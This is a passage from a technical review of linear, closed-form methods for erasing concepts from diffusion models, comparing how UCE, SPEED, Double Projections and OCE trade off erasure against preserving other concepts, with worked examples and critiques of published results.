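The last factor is M = (I + G)⁻¹G. Each diagonal entry is the share of a target's required change that the target itself receives. For i ≠ j, the entry in row i and column j is the share of target i's required change that target j receives, which is the interference between them. With a single target, G is one number ρ, and M is ρ/(1 + ρ), the fraction that Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) derive for language models in *MetaKE*.

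For two targets of length one and a uniform penalty of 0.1, the shares are:

| Cosine | Own change | Other target's change | Received if changes are equal | Received if changes are opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 7% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 52% | 43% | 95% | 9% |

When two targets have a cosine similarity of 0.99, changing them in opposite directions would take a fourteenfold update, which the penalty prevents. The weights hardly change along the direction separating the targets, so each concept gets only 9% of its intended change. Checking only the size of the update would not reveal this failure. If both targets need the same change, each gets more of it than it would if edited alone.

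Dai and colleagues prove that adding another target can only lower the share of its own change that an existing target receives. In the example, adding Cruise, at a cosine of 0.6, lowers Clinton's share from 91% to 87%. The effect on the edit depends on what replaces the missing 4 percentage points. Shares also vary between concepts in one model. Liu and colleagues measured ρ for 500 edits and found that the 95th percentile was 48.9 times the 5th on one dataset of questions and 4 to 5 times on another. A 49-fold gap is large if ρ runs from 1 to 49, because the share rises from 50% to 98%, but trivial if ρ starts at 49, because the share is already 98%.

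Tian and colleagues split the achieved change in the same way, into "signal" and "crosstalk", and conclude that the input vectors should be as orthogonal as possible. They add up the lengths of the leaks and ignore their directions, so they count a leak from a near-synonym as damage even when both need the same change. They also treat interference as proportional to cosine similarity, but that proportionality fails as the penalty becomes small. For example, Clinton and Cruise have a cosine similarity of 0.6 but do not interfere in the exact solution. Tian and colleagues improved the editing of long texts by cutting them at surprising words, which reduced the average similarity between segments from 0.594 to 0.509. On Llama-2-7B, a measure of word overlap with the desired text rose from 42.3 to 50.1. However, the new cuts also kept sentences and equations whole, which could have helped by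 itself.

The exact solution is the limit of the penalised one as the weight on the edits grows, as *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) shows for language models. The limit is

D = RG⁻¹CᵀK0⁻¹

This update disturbs the retained concepts least among all those that meet every target exactly. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) derived it in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* under the name EMMET. G has an inverse when the targets are linearly independent, and they propose checking this beforehand and removing any facts that break the condition. They found that G was usually invertible but often so close to having no inverse that rounding errors became large, so they added 0.1 to each diagonal entry, which reintroduces the penalty. By the same rearrangement as above, R(G + 0.1I)⁻¹CᵀK0⁻¹ equals RCᵀ(CCᵀ + 0.1K0)⁻¹, which is MEMIT's formula with a weight of 0.1 on retention.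 This makes it less surprising that they found very similar performance for the two methods.

Erasing several concepts jointly can work almost as well as erasing them one at a time. When Gandikota and colleagues erased their ten kinds of object in one solve, the classifier's accuracy on them fell to 4.0%, compared with 2.6% when each was erased separately. The CLIP score on everyday captions was 31.02, compared with 31.32 for the original model. They also combined artists, professions and nudity in a single edited model. Its gender score was 0.27, compared with 0.22 from correcting the professions alone, but images classified as nude fell by 58%, more than the 49% from erasing nudity alone. The ten objects are dissimilar, such as a church and a fish, and more similar concepts could interfere more. *HOSE* (2026) predicts that unrelated concepts overlap little and related ones interact, but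 its experiments mostly erase one concept at a time. The amount of overlap in real embeddings has to be measured.

### How many concepts fit

Retained concepts add further columns, C0, to the exact problem, each with a required change of zero. Some D satisfies both DC = R and DC0 = 0 exactly when Rx = 0 for every x and y with Cx + C0y = 0. For example, if Clinton's embedding is a weighted sum of retained embeddings, the output for it can't change, because the outputs for the retained embeddings are fixed.

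Dependences among the retained concepts themselves do no harm, since zero changes are consistent with any of them. By linearity, an edit that leaves two retained concepts alone also leaves every mixture of them alone. For the edit to work with any choice of anchors, the targets must be independent of each other and of the retained span. A space with d dimensions has room for only d independent directions, so

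number of targets + rank of C0 ≤ d

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, where d is 768, an editor with 100 targets can therefore protect at most 668 independent directions exactly, though any number of concepts may lie in their span. Null-space methods, including that of Zhang and colleagues, build the edit only from directions orthogonal to the retained concepts.

UCE exceeds this limit. The artificial retained concepts that make its matrix invertible already cover all 768 directions, so exact retention would allow no edit, and the formula has to trade erasure against retention. The erasure of 100 artists was part of a larger test in which Gandikota and colleagues erased n artists and retained 1,000 − n, so the total was always 1,000 names, more than the number of dimensions.

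| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Damage may start at a certain point because erasing more artists moves more names towards the anchor and leaves fewer retained names to limit changes to the weights. The total number of names can't explain it alone, because that is 1,000 whether the editor erases 100 or 500. Gandikota and colleagues suspect instead that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well in general. The table is consistent with both explanations. In another test, they erased ten artists and found almost no interference with artists on neither list once at least 500 others were retained. Linearity predicts this result if 500 artists span most of the directions that artists' names use.

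The capacity count is an upper limit, and edits in language models fail well below the corresponding limit. Input vectors in GPT2-XL have 6,400 entries, but Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT could write only about 1,024 facts into one layer before it began to fail. A batch of 10,000 facts in that layer would exceed the 6,400 limit, so it could not have an exact solution for arbitrary changes, and G would have no inverse without the added 0.1.

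### What the linear equations leave out

Everything so far concerns the outputs of W_K and W_V, but the image also depends on later operations, including a softmax over the attention scores computed from the keys. Suppose a prompt names both Clinton and Murray, and at some location in the image their tokens have equal scores and each get half the attention. If an edit raises Clinton's score by 2 and leaves Murray's key and value unchanged, Murray's share of the attention still falls to 12%. DC0 = 0 therefore does not protect Murray in a picture with Clinton. Raising Clinton's score by another 2 cuts Murray's share to 2%, a smaller drop than the first, so equal changes to a key don't have equal effects. The attention weights then multiply the values, so the effects of the key edit and the value edit aren't additive either.

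Later layers compound this because the output of one cross-attention layer feeds into the queries of the next. The attention there can shift even for a token whose key hasn't changed, and the process repeats at every denoising step.

A small error in the value matrices' outputs doesn't guarantee a good image. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tracked interference, measured as changes in those outputs, while several methods each erased 100 celebrities one after another, replacing each with "person". On everyday captions and on the erased Tom Cruise, UCE ended with slightly less interference than CEASE, the paper's own method, but generated far worse images. This may be partly because UCE's interference on "person" was about a thousand times greater. The order of edits also plays a role in such a sequence.

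Prompts that combine concepts raise a different difficulty, because the text encoder mixes the words of a prompt. If the layer received a weighted sum of two target embeddings, the edit would produce the same weighted sum of their required changes. Instead, in "Bill Clinton and Tom Cruise on a boat", the layer receives c + e for each name, where c is the target embedding and e is the shift caused by context. The edit then changes the output by r + De instead of the required r, so a large D can cause errors even for the targets. If two target embeddings have a cosine of 0.99 and require opposite changes, a shift of length 0.05 can alter the result by up to 70% of the length of r.

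The meaning of a phrase may not follow from the meanings of its words. Gandikota and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew "a person" as a man in 50% of images and "a successful person" as a man in 88%, although neither "successful" nor "person" specifies a gender. Someone who checked "person" for gender balance would find nothing to correct, despite the imbalance in "successful person".

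## How can an edit leave other concepts unchanged?

UCE protects Bill Murray by penalising changes to his output, which limits those changes but doesn't rule them out. In the two-arrow example, his output still moved by 4% of the required change when his term had ten times the usual weight. Zhang et al. and Li et al. each analysed this leftover damage, then replaced the penalty with a constraint that sets the damage to zero.

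### Why a penalty leaves some damage

UCE's update for a single target, D = r cᵀN⁻¹, moves every output along r. The shift of a retained concept with embedding p, as a fraction of the target's, is therefore

|cᵀN⁻¹p| / cᵀN⁻¹c

According to Zhang and colleagues' theorem, if the weighted overlap cᵀN⁻¹p is at least λ times cᵀN⁻¹c, the retained concept moves at least λ times as far as the target. This follows directly from the formula, but it doesn't establish how large λ is for real concepts.

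The fraction itself is more useful because it shows when the damage disappears. If K0 has an inverse, replacing N with K0 doesn't change the fraction. In the two-arrow example, with an identity term and a weight of w on Murray, it equals 1/(2 + w). Raising w from 10 to 1,000 lowers Murray's relative shift from 8% to 0.1%, but no finite weight brings it to zero. But if K0 contains only named concepts and the target lies outside their span, least squares can meet every requirement exactly, and the fraction is zero. The damage therefore comes from the identity matrix that UCE adds to make N invertible, or from a retained list that spans the whole space.

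Li and colleagues try to prove that the damage can never be zero. They give the erasure term a weight α, the named retained concepts a weight β and the identity matrix a weight λ, and write M = αCCᵀ + βC0C0ᵀ + λI. Their bound on the total retention error is

‖DC0‖² ≥ α² σ_min² σ_r² k² ‖C0‖² / ‖M‖²

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. σ_min is the smallest singular value of W0, σ_r is the smallest nonzero singular value of (A − C)Cᵀ, and k is another positive constant. Every factor on the right is positive, so the error would have to be positive too.

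The bound fails when the target is orthogonal to every retained embedding. UCE's update then has no effect on any of them, but the bound's right-hand side is still positive. The derivation wrongly treats σ_r as the smallest factor by which (A − C)Cᵀ stretches any direction, when with few targets that matrix sends most directions to zero.

A corrected statement is easy to get for one target. With α = 1 and ρ = cᵀK0⁻¹c, the shifts of the retained concepts are

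DC0 = r cᵀC0 (βC0ᵀC0 + λI)⁻¹ / (1 + ρ)

The matrix in brackets always has an inverse when λ is positive. If r isn't zero, the shifts therefore all vanish only when cᵀC0 = 0, which means the target is orthogonal to every retained embedding. Otherwise, at least one retained concept moves. Real embeddings would be exactly orthogonal only by coincidence, so Li and colleagues' conclusion holds in practice. But the formula sets no minimum size for the shifts, and a small overlap can cause a negligible one.

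### Replacing the penalty with a constraint

The condition DC0 = 0 means that every row of D has an inner product of zero with every retained embedding. In other words, the rows must lie in the null space of the retained concepts. The matrix

P = I − C0C0⁺

projects any vector onto that space. Since PC0 = 0, every matrix of the form D = ZP meets the condition. Conversely, any D that meets the condition satisfies D = DP, so this form leaves out no permissible edit.

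For a single target, the erasure equation becomes ZPc = r. Let n = Pc, the part of the target's embedding that is perpendicular to every retained embedding. The smallest solution is

D = r nᵀ / ‖n‖²

The edit changes the target's output by the full amount because nᵀc = ‖n‖², and it leaves the retained concepts' outputs unchanged because nᵀC0 = 0. For example, if the target Clinton is (1, 1) and the retained concept Murray is (1, 0), then n = (0, 1) and D = r(0, 1). This changes Clinton's output by r and leaves Murray's unchanged.

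Protecting some concepts can make an edit change unlisted concepts more. The smallest unprotected edit, r(1, 1)/2, would move an unlisted concept at (0, 1) by half of r. The constrained edit moves that concept by all of r, because the edit can use only the northward part of Clinton's arrow.

With several targets, the smallest least-squares solution is D = R(PC)⁺. This is the earlier joint solution with each target replaced by its projection, so compatibility now depends on the projected embeddings. Suppose Tom Cruise's embedding is (−1, 1), at right angles to Clinton's. Without retained concepts, the two edits are additive. When Murray is retained, both targets' embeddings project to (0, 1), so any D that leaves Murray's output unchanged must add the same vector to both targets' outputs. Checking the angles between the targets before projection would miss this conflict.

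Null-space constraints are older than concept erasure. Li and colleagues trace them to 2021 work on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. The researchers projected each training step onto the null space of the data from earlier tasks, so that new learning would not disturb old outputs. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied such a constraint to editing facts in language models. It projects the weight change onto the null space of the knowledge to be preserved before adding it to the weights. Fang and colleagues report that this projection takes a single line of code and improved most existing methods of the same family by 36.7% on average, in tests on models including LLaMA3, GPT2-XL and GPT-J.

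As *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* points out, fine-tuning methods for erasure usually encourage preservation of other concepts through extra loss terms rather than building it into the form of the edit.

### Double Projections

Zhang and colleagues combine the constraint with a way of computing the anchor. An editor names several safe concepts, whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix S. The first projection takes the target onto their span:

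a = S(SᵀS)⁺Sᵀc

A broader safe set brings the anchor closer to the target and usually makes D smaller. But if the target lies in the span of the safe concepts, its projection is the target itself, so the required change is zero and the edit erases nothing.

The second projection is the null-space constraint. Zhang and colleagues start from an objective with two unknowns, the weights and the anchor. Other methods would optimise these in turn until both converge. Double Projections solves for each once, so the procedure is closed-form but only approximates the best pair.

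In their main experiments, they gave each target a single anchor, shared by UCE and their own method. The first projection therefore had no effect, and the results mostly reflect the second. They tried a larger safe set on one concept, the church in FLUX. With "factory" as the only anchor, a classifier still recognised a church in 12% of the images. With "tower" and "factory", it recognised one in 3%, and the average loss on other classes fell from 0.3 to 0.1 points. Without a run using "tower" alone, it's hard to know whether the mixture helped or "tower" was simply the better anchor.

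#### Protecting only the main directions

A long retained list may leave no null space at all. Zhang and colleagues then protect only the directions that the retained embeddings use most. The singular value decomposition of C0 ranks these directions and gives each one a singular value, σ1 for the most used, σ2 for the next, and so on. If the edit is perpendicular to the first k of them, every retained embedding p satisfies

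‖Dp‖ ≤ ‖D‖ σ_(k+1)

where ‖D‖ is the largest factor by which D stretches any input. If k equals the rank of C0, the next singular value is zero and the protection is exact.

Suppose the retained embeddings lie on a flat map, with a singular value of 10 in the east–west direction and 0.1 in the north–south direction. They span the map, so no edit can change the target's output and leave all of theirs exactly unchanged. If the editor leaves the weaker direction unprotected, a target of length one pointing north-east has a free component of length 0.71 in that direction. The update then has size ‖r‖/0.71, where r is the required change, and the bound limits each retained shift to 0.1/0.71, or 14%, of ‖r‖.

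Protecting fewer directions makes the next singular value larger, which raises this bound. It also gives the target a longer free component, which lowers the bound by making the update smaller. Neither effect dominates in general, so finding the best k requires trying several values.

A second theorem concerns the targets. With P_k as the projection that removes the first k directions, the achieved changes are

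DC = RΠ

where Π projects onto the row space of P_kC. If the projected targets are independent, Π is the identity and every target gets exactly its required change. If they aren't, Π mixes the changes. In the example where Clinton and Cruise both project onto (0, 1), each would get the average of the two required changes. Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum length for each target's shift under some further conditions, but a shift can be long and still miss the anchor's output.

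They also argue that the list can be short. They cite experiments with AGE, a fine-tuning method that searches for good anchors, in which erasing a concept mainly affected a small group of related ones. If that holds generally, listing a few concepts closely related to the target should be enough.

### The price of exact retention

Take a target and a retained concept whose embeddings both have length one and have a cosine of p. The free component of the target then has length √(1 − p²), so an edit that protects the retained concept is

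1/√(1 − p²)

times as large as one that doesn't. The factor is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. At a cosine of 1 the target lies inside the retained span, and no exact edit exists.

The table compares the constrained edit with one that uses a penalty, with a weight of 1 on the retained concept and 0.1 on the identity matrix. The constrained edit always makes the full change to the target and none to the retained concept. Edit sizes are shown as multiples of the size of the smallest unprotected edit.

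| Cosine | Target's share, penalty | Retained concept's shift, penalty | Size of update, penalty | Size of update, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 5% | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 23% | 1.22 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 52% | 43% | 0.80 | 7.09 |

At a cosine of 0.99, the penalty hardly separates the two concepts, while the constraint separates them perfectly by amplifying the small difference between them. The constraint also amplifies shifts in Murray's embedding caused by other words in the prompt. A shift of length 0.05 could change the constrained edit's output by up to 35% of r, compared with 4% under the penalty. The constraint would still usually preserve Murray better, since the penalty changes Murray's output by 43% of r even without any context. But the constraint guarantees zero change only for the exact vectors on the list and their mixtures.

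With more than one retained concept, p is the cosine between the target and its projection onto the whole retained span. p can be high even if the target isn't close to any single retained concept. Suppose the target has a cosine of 0.3 with each of ten mutually orthogonal retained embeddings. Retaining only one of them would make the update 5% larger than retaining none. Retaining all ten would make it 3.2 times as large, and adding an eleventh like them would make it 10 times as large. An editor who looks only at the most similar retained concept can badly underestimate the size of the update.

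SPEED, Li and colleagues' method, limits the size of the update by adding a penalty ‖DP‖² to the constrained problem. For one target without further conditions, the target's share of the required change becomes

‖n‖² / (‖n‖² + 1)

Retention is still exact, but erasure no longer is. For example, if the target's embedding has length 10 and a cosine of 0.99 with the retained span, the edit makes only 67% of the intended change to the target. Li and colleagues say the null-space projection brings the retention error to zero without compromising erasure. That is close to true only when much of the target's embedding lies outside the retained span.

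### How SPEED chooses what to retain

A longer retained list protects more concepts, but each new independent concept removes a dimension from the null space. For their experiments on cartoon characters, Li and colleagues collected 1,352 fictional characters from Wikipedia, all with at least 500,000 page views between 2020 and 2023. For those on painters, they used 1,734 artistic styles. Both lists have more entries than the embedding space has dimensions (768), so either could span the whole space and leave no null space.

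A null-space method can give the edit more directions to use by treating small singular values as zero, as AlphaEdit does. SPEED uses a cutoff of 0.1 on the singular values of C0C0ᵀ when it erases a few concepts and 0.0001 when it erases many celebrities. The singular values of C0C0ᵀ are the squares of those of C0, so with a cutoff of 0.1, a retained embedding can have a component of up to √0.1, or 0.32, that the edit can act on. Li and colleagues found that images of retained concepts got worse as the list of those concepts grew, and they attribute this to the approximation. SPEED therefore changes the list in three ways before it computes the edit.

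#### Filtering

The first step drops concepts that the edit would barely affect. It computes an update with no retained concepts and only a penalty on the size of D, and measures how far each concept on the list would move. Concepts whose squared shift is above the average stay on the list. For a single target, the shift of a concept c0 is

r cᵀc0 / (1 + ‖c‖²)

so the filter ranks concepts by the size of their inner product with the target.

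A weakness of this test is that it measures the effect of the trial edit, which the editor never applies. Suppose Murray is at (1, 0), Clinton at (0.6, 0.8) and a third person at (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to Clinton. The trial edit doesn't move the third person at all, so the filter keeps Murray on the list and drops the third person. The constrained edit then points along the second axis and moves the third person by (0.6/0.8)r, or 75% of r. The test doesn't detect this movement. Some loss was unavoidable, because Murray and the third person together span the plane, so keeping both on the list would have prevented the edit.

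#### Augmentation

The second step adds variations of the concepts that the first step kept. SPEED makes ten variations of each concept and filters them again. It moves each embedding along the direction that W0 stretches least, so that the variation produces nearly the same output as the original. Random noise would produce many embeddings that correspond to no sensible image, and each would use up part of the null space.

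All the variations for a given matrix move along one direction, so together they add at most one dimension to the retained span. In an exact null-space method, ten variations should therefore protect no more than one variation does. Yet Li and colleagues found that retention improved from one variation to ten and worsened from ten to twenty. They explain this as a balance between covering more concepts and narrowing the null space. A more specific explanation is that extra variations change the singular values, which changes which directions fall below the cutoff.

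#### Equality constraints

The third step exactly protects two embeddings that affect every image. One is the embedding of the marker at the start of the prompt, which is the same for every prompt because CLIP's encoder reads from left to right. The other is the embedding of the empty prompt. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion compares its predictions with and without the user's prompt and exaggerates the difference, so an edit that changed the empty prompt would affect every image. Li and colleagues make these embeddings the columns of C2 and impose DC2 = 0 as a separate condition. Adding them to the retained list wouldn't guarantee the same protection, because the cutoff makes the list's null space approximate.

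The complete problem still has a closed-form solution:

D = RCᵀPQM

where M = (CCᵀP + I)⁻¹ and Q = I − MC2(C2ᵀPMC2)⁻¹C2ᵀP. The factor P keeps the edit within the null space of the refined list, M accounts for the penalty on the size of the update, and Q removes whatever would act on the two fixed embeddings.

### How much the refinements help

To test each step, Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh and measured the FID between images generated before and after the edit for Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio. The first row below shows the plain null-space method from AlphaEdit, and the next three add SPEED's steps in turn. The original model's CLIP score for Van Gogh is 28.75.

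| Version | CLIP score for Van Gogh (lower is better) | Mean FID for the other painters (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space constraint only | 27.20 | 50.43 |
| With equality constraints | 27.20 | 48.17 |
| With filtering as well | 26.68 | 38.02 |
| With augmentation as well | 26.29 | 29.35 |

Filtering accounts for about half of the improvement, which suggests that the main problem was having too many concepts in the retained list. Replacing the directed variations with random noise gave an FID of 32.62, so most of the gain from augmentation doesn't depend on choosing the direction carefully.

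UCE's FID averages 44.46 over the same four painters, better than the plain null-space method's 50.43. So a hard constraint on a badly chosen list did more damage than UCE's soft penalty. But UCE also erased less, lowering Van Gogh's CLIP score only to 28.10, and a weaker edit tends to disturb other painters less.

SPEED retains other concepts better than UCE not only because of the null space but also because it edits only the value matrices, while UCE edits both the keys and the values. When Li and colleagues applied SPEED to both, the mean FID for the other painters rose from 29.35 to 42.02, only slightly below UCE's, so most of the gap in retention closes when the two methods edit the same matrices. SPEED still removed much more of Van Gogh's style than UCE at a similar FID, with a CLIP score of 26.24.

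In another experiment, Li and colleagues erased Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob. They generated 800 images for each character and measured the drift in two characters they wanted to keep.

| Characters erased | Pikachu, SPEED | Pikachu, UCE | Hello Kitty, SPEED | Hello Kitty, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.81 | 19.06 | 21.74 | 27.86 |
| 2 | 22.51 | 23.51 | 28.23 | 31.76 |
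| 3 | 21.40 | 29.20 | 26.22 | 38.15 |

When the number of targets rose from one to three, Pikachu's FID increased by 4.59 with SPEED and by 10.14 with UCE. This would be expected if a penalty lets damage accumulate and a constraint limits it. But the trend isn't smooth. With two targets, SPEED was only one point ahead on Pikachu, and its scores improved when SpongeBob was added as the third. SpongeBob's CLIP score also fell further with UCE, to 19.08 compared with 21.39 with SPEED, so UCE edited the third character more strongly and may have disturbed the others more as a result.

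Li and colleagues checked that SPEED erases enough despite its higher CLIP scores by showing 30 people images from SPEED and RECE. The viewers judged the character gone in 98.47% of SPEED's images and 98.76% of RECE's, so RECE's lower scores came with almost no visible benefit.

SPEED's advantage also varied by concept. UCE preserved Monet better than SPEED did when Li and colleagues erased Picasso (an FID of 16.72 compared with 19.87), and Picasso better when they erased Monet (38.73 compared with 41.21), although they write that SPEED had the lowest FID for all non-target concepts. Both cases may be hard for SPEED because the two painters' embeddings are similar, which would fit the cost formula, but they didn't measure that similarity.

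### Why retention is still imperfect

The clearest results for a null-space constraint come from FLUX, where Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layers to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time.

| | Original model | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the erased object | 90.6% | 23.9% | 1.0% |
| Average drop on the other nine | – | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |

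The paper's text gives UCE's drop in accuracy on the other objects as 23.9%, but that figure is UCE's accuracy on the erased objects. The correct drop is 2.2 points, so Double Projections still does better, but by a much smaller margin than the text suggests.

Double Projections adds a constraint on retention, but it improves on UCE more in erasure than in retention. Its edit has no identity penalty, so it can apply the full intended change to the target. That penalty weakens UCE's edits most when embeddings are short, and short token vectors at this layer could explain why UCE left most churches, gas pumps and golf balls recognisable. Double Projections left 12%, 0% and 1% recognisable, respectively.

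UCE edits only the last token, which also affects retention. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a Stable Diffusion test with all tokens edited, UCE's drop on other objects shrank from 20.8 to 16.2 points. Double Projections had a drop of 3.3 points, so token handling explains only a small part of the gap between the two methods.

Zhang and colleagues then erased the concept "cassette player" from FLUX and tested seven other classes, including elephants, airliners and volleyballs. Average accuracy fell by 0.43 points with Double Projections and 4.43 with UCE. Accuracy on loudspeakers, the class most similar to a cassette player, rose slightly with both. They present this as a test of generalisation beyond the list of concepts to retain, but they also say the list includes a concept similar to the target, apparently the loudspeaker. The results are therefore weak evidence about unlisted concepts.

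If DC0 = 0 held for everything the layer receives, the retained objects would look exactly as before. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why they don't in Stable Diffusion. The first is position. The text encoder adds a vector q to each token's embedding c0 to mark its place in the prompt, so an edit with Dc0 = 0 still produces

D(c0 + q) = Dq

which is generally not zero. A retained word can appear anywhere in a prompt, and they consider it infeasible to require Dq = 0 for every position. The second reason is that self-attention mixes the surrounding words into each embedding.

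The first explanation needs a correction for Stable Diffusion. CLIP's encoder adds the position vectors at its input, and many nonlinear operations follow before the cross-attention layers that the edit changes. Those layers therefore receive a vector that depends on the position and the context in a complicated way, so no short list of extra columns in C0 covers every version of a retained word. Adding 77 columns, one for each position in the encoder, would be enough if the layers received the simple sum c0 + q instead.

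Editing FLUX at the embedding layers avoids both problems, because the constraint then applies to the exact vector the layer receives. The remaining drop of 0.6 points is small enough that it could be classifier noise, but the images did change. Identical images would have an LPIPS distance of zero, and the average for non-target objects was 0.058, about half of UCE's 0.118. UCE did slightly better in the tench row, with 0.112 compared with 0.135.

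Position and self-attention can't explain these changes, since the edit comes before both. One possible cause is that the prompts contained words outside the retained span, such as "photo", whose vectors the edit could change. The encoder would then pass the effect on to the retained object's name. Truncating the list would have a similar effect, because it leaves even the listed embeddings with a component the edit can change.

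## What changes if concepts are projected or rotated away instead of redirected?

UCE, SPEED and Double Projections map each target to the output its anchor produced before the edit. With 100 targets, one matrix has to meet 100 separate requirements, each tied to a fixed text embedding. Several methods from 2026 loosen or drop these requirements. Most of them remove the directions specific to the targets without defining exactly what replaces them. One rotates the layer's outputs instead.

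### The case for rotation

In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) base their method, OCE, on two claims about the columns of a weight matrix. They claim that a concept's meaning depends much more on the columns' directions than on their lengths, and that the model generates good images only if the angles between the columns stay the same.

Their evidence is a test on the concept "cat", in which they changed the key and value matrices in three ways. Halving every weight had a negligible effect on the cats. Rotating all the columns together by a small amount clearly changed what the images showed, and rotating each column separately ruined image quality. Adding a matrix D to the weights generally changes both lengths and angles, so they multiply instead:

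W = PW0, with PᵀP = I

A matrix P with this property is called orthogonal. (This P is not the null-space projection P from the previous section.) An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the whole output space, so it preserves the lengths of all outputs and the angles between them.

The cat test is weak evidence for this. Halving every weight keeps all concepts in proportion, but an erasure changes one concept relative to the others. As the earlier softmax example showed, raising one token's score can take most of the attention from another. Rotating each column separately scrambles the output for every prompt, so it provides little evidence about a small, targeted D. An additive edit with DC0 = 0 also preserves every length and angle among the retained outputs. OCE is itself an additive edit, with D = (P − I)W0, so the question is whether restricting D to this form helps.

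### Solving for the rotation

The first version of OCE keeps the vector-by-vector aims of UCE. Put the current outputs in X = W0[C, C0] and the desired ones in Y = W0[A, C0], and look for the orthogonal P that minimises ‖PX − Y‖². This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966. Because P doesn't change lengths, expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on P, and the task becomes to maximise

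tr(PᵀM), where M = YXᵀ = W0(ACᵀ + C0C0ᵀ)W0ᵀ

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A singular value decomposition writes M as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of VᵀPᵀU. That matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when they are all 1 on the diagonal. The solution is therefore

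P = UVᵀ

The conditions for an exact fit are much stricter than for an additive edit. Since P preserves inner products, PX = Y is possible only if XᵀX = YᵀY. With one target, the anchor's and target's outputs must have equal lengths and equal inner products with each retained output. Real embeddings would meet these conditions only by coincidence.

Suppose Murray's output points east, Clinton's points 30 degrees north of east, and the anchor's points north, all with length one. The best P turns the plane by 30 degrees, which moves Clinton's output halfway to the anchor and Murray's to where Clinton's used to be. With ten times the weight on preserving Murray, both outputs turn by only 4.7 degrees. An additive edit could move Clinton's output all the way to the anchor and leave Murray's unchanged if the two embeddings were linearly independent.

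In a space with more dimensions, the rotation can disturb retained outputs less, because P can rotate only the plane that contains the target's and the anchor's outputs. A retained output then moves in proportion to its component in that plane, so overlap with the anchor moves it as much as the same overlap with the target. The anchor's own output rotates by the same angle as the target's.

P would leave every retained output unchanged only if it acted as the identity on the span of those outputs. Sun and colleagues' retention term includes an average over all the tokens in 30,000 MS-COCO captions, and the outputs for those tokens probably span the entire output space. In that case, only P = I would retain everything, and it would erase nothing. OCE, like UCE, therefore fits a compromise between erasure and retention.

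### Treating all targets as one subspace

Sun and colleagues found that exact alignment of many targets creates conflicting constraints. A shared anchor, which was the easy case for additive edits, makes this conflict unavoidable for rotations. A rotation preserves the distances between outputs, so it can't send 100 different celebrities to the single output for "celebrity".

They therefore replace the individual targets with the subspace that their outputs span. An earlier method, *SuMa* (2025), also mapped a target subspace to a reference subspace, but by fine-tuning. In OCE, let T be the projection onto the span of the targets' outputs and T* the projection onto the span of the anchors'. The new objective is to minimise

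−‖PT − (I − T*)‖² + ‖PW0C0 − W0C0‖²

The same decomposition solves it, now with

M = −(I − T*)T + W0C0C0ᵀW0ᵀ

and a separate weight on each term. (The paper's main text has T(I − T*) in the first term, which would give the inverse rotation if used with P = UVᵀ. The derivation in its appendix has the order shown here.)

The formula pushes each target output away from its own distinctive direction, which is slightly different from suppressing the parts of the targets that lie outside the anchor subspace, as Sun and colleagues describe it. For a target output g of length one, whose component outside the anchor subspace is u, the erasure term is smallest when Pg points directly away from u. The term doesn't set a destination, so where the output lands depends on the weights given to erasure and retention. Suppose a target and its anchor are 30 degrees apart and the retention term protects all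 directions equally. With equal weights on the two terms, the target turns 14 degrees towards the anchor's old output. With twice the weight on erasure, it lands exactly on the anchor's old direction, and with three times the weight it goes 16 degrees past.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that outputs may fall between concepts rather than match a specific anchor, which limits OCE's use for editing. This matters less when removing a celebrity than when turning Snoopy into a dog. Their tests suggest that the anchor has little influence. When they erased 100 celebrities, erased accuracy was 3.44% with "celebrity" as the anchor and 4.48% with "car", while retained accuracy was 94.42% and 94.68%. If each concept has one vector, a single anchor removes only one direction from the many that 100 targets span, so it hardly changes the formula.

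The same celebrity test compares the vector-by-vector and subspace objectives. The unedited model's erased accuracy is 99.17% and its retained accuracy 97.51%.

| Erasure | Retention | Erased accuracy | Retained accuracy | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector by vector | Vector by vector | 7.59% | 91.37% | 20.79 |
| Subspace | Subspace | 4.54% | 93.01% | 18.10 |
| Subspace | Vector by vector | 3.44% | 94.42% | 18.33 |

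Subspace erasure improves both accuracies. Some of the improvement could come from the choice of weights, because changing them moved OCE's erased accuracy between 1.84% and 7.70%. But at a weight that gave 7.70%, close to the result for vector-by-vector erasure, subspace erasure still had a retained accuracy of 93.48%, about two points higher than vector-by-vector erasure. The evidence for retaining concepts vector by vector is weaker. With 500 images per group, it does better than subspace retention by about seven images of retained people and five or six of erased people, and its FID is slightly worse.

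The captions helped more. When Sun and colleagues replaced the caption average with a uniform penalty like UCE's, accuracy on erased concepts rose to 6.72% and FID to 22.76, while accuracy on retained concepts stayed at 94.32%. The retention term names the same 100 people used to measure retention, so none of these figures measures the effect on other celebrities.

OCE's experiments edit only the key matrices, so Clinton's value vector stays the same. The edit works by changing how much attention his token gets at each location.

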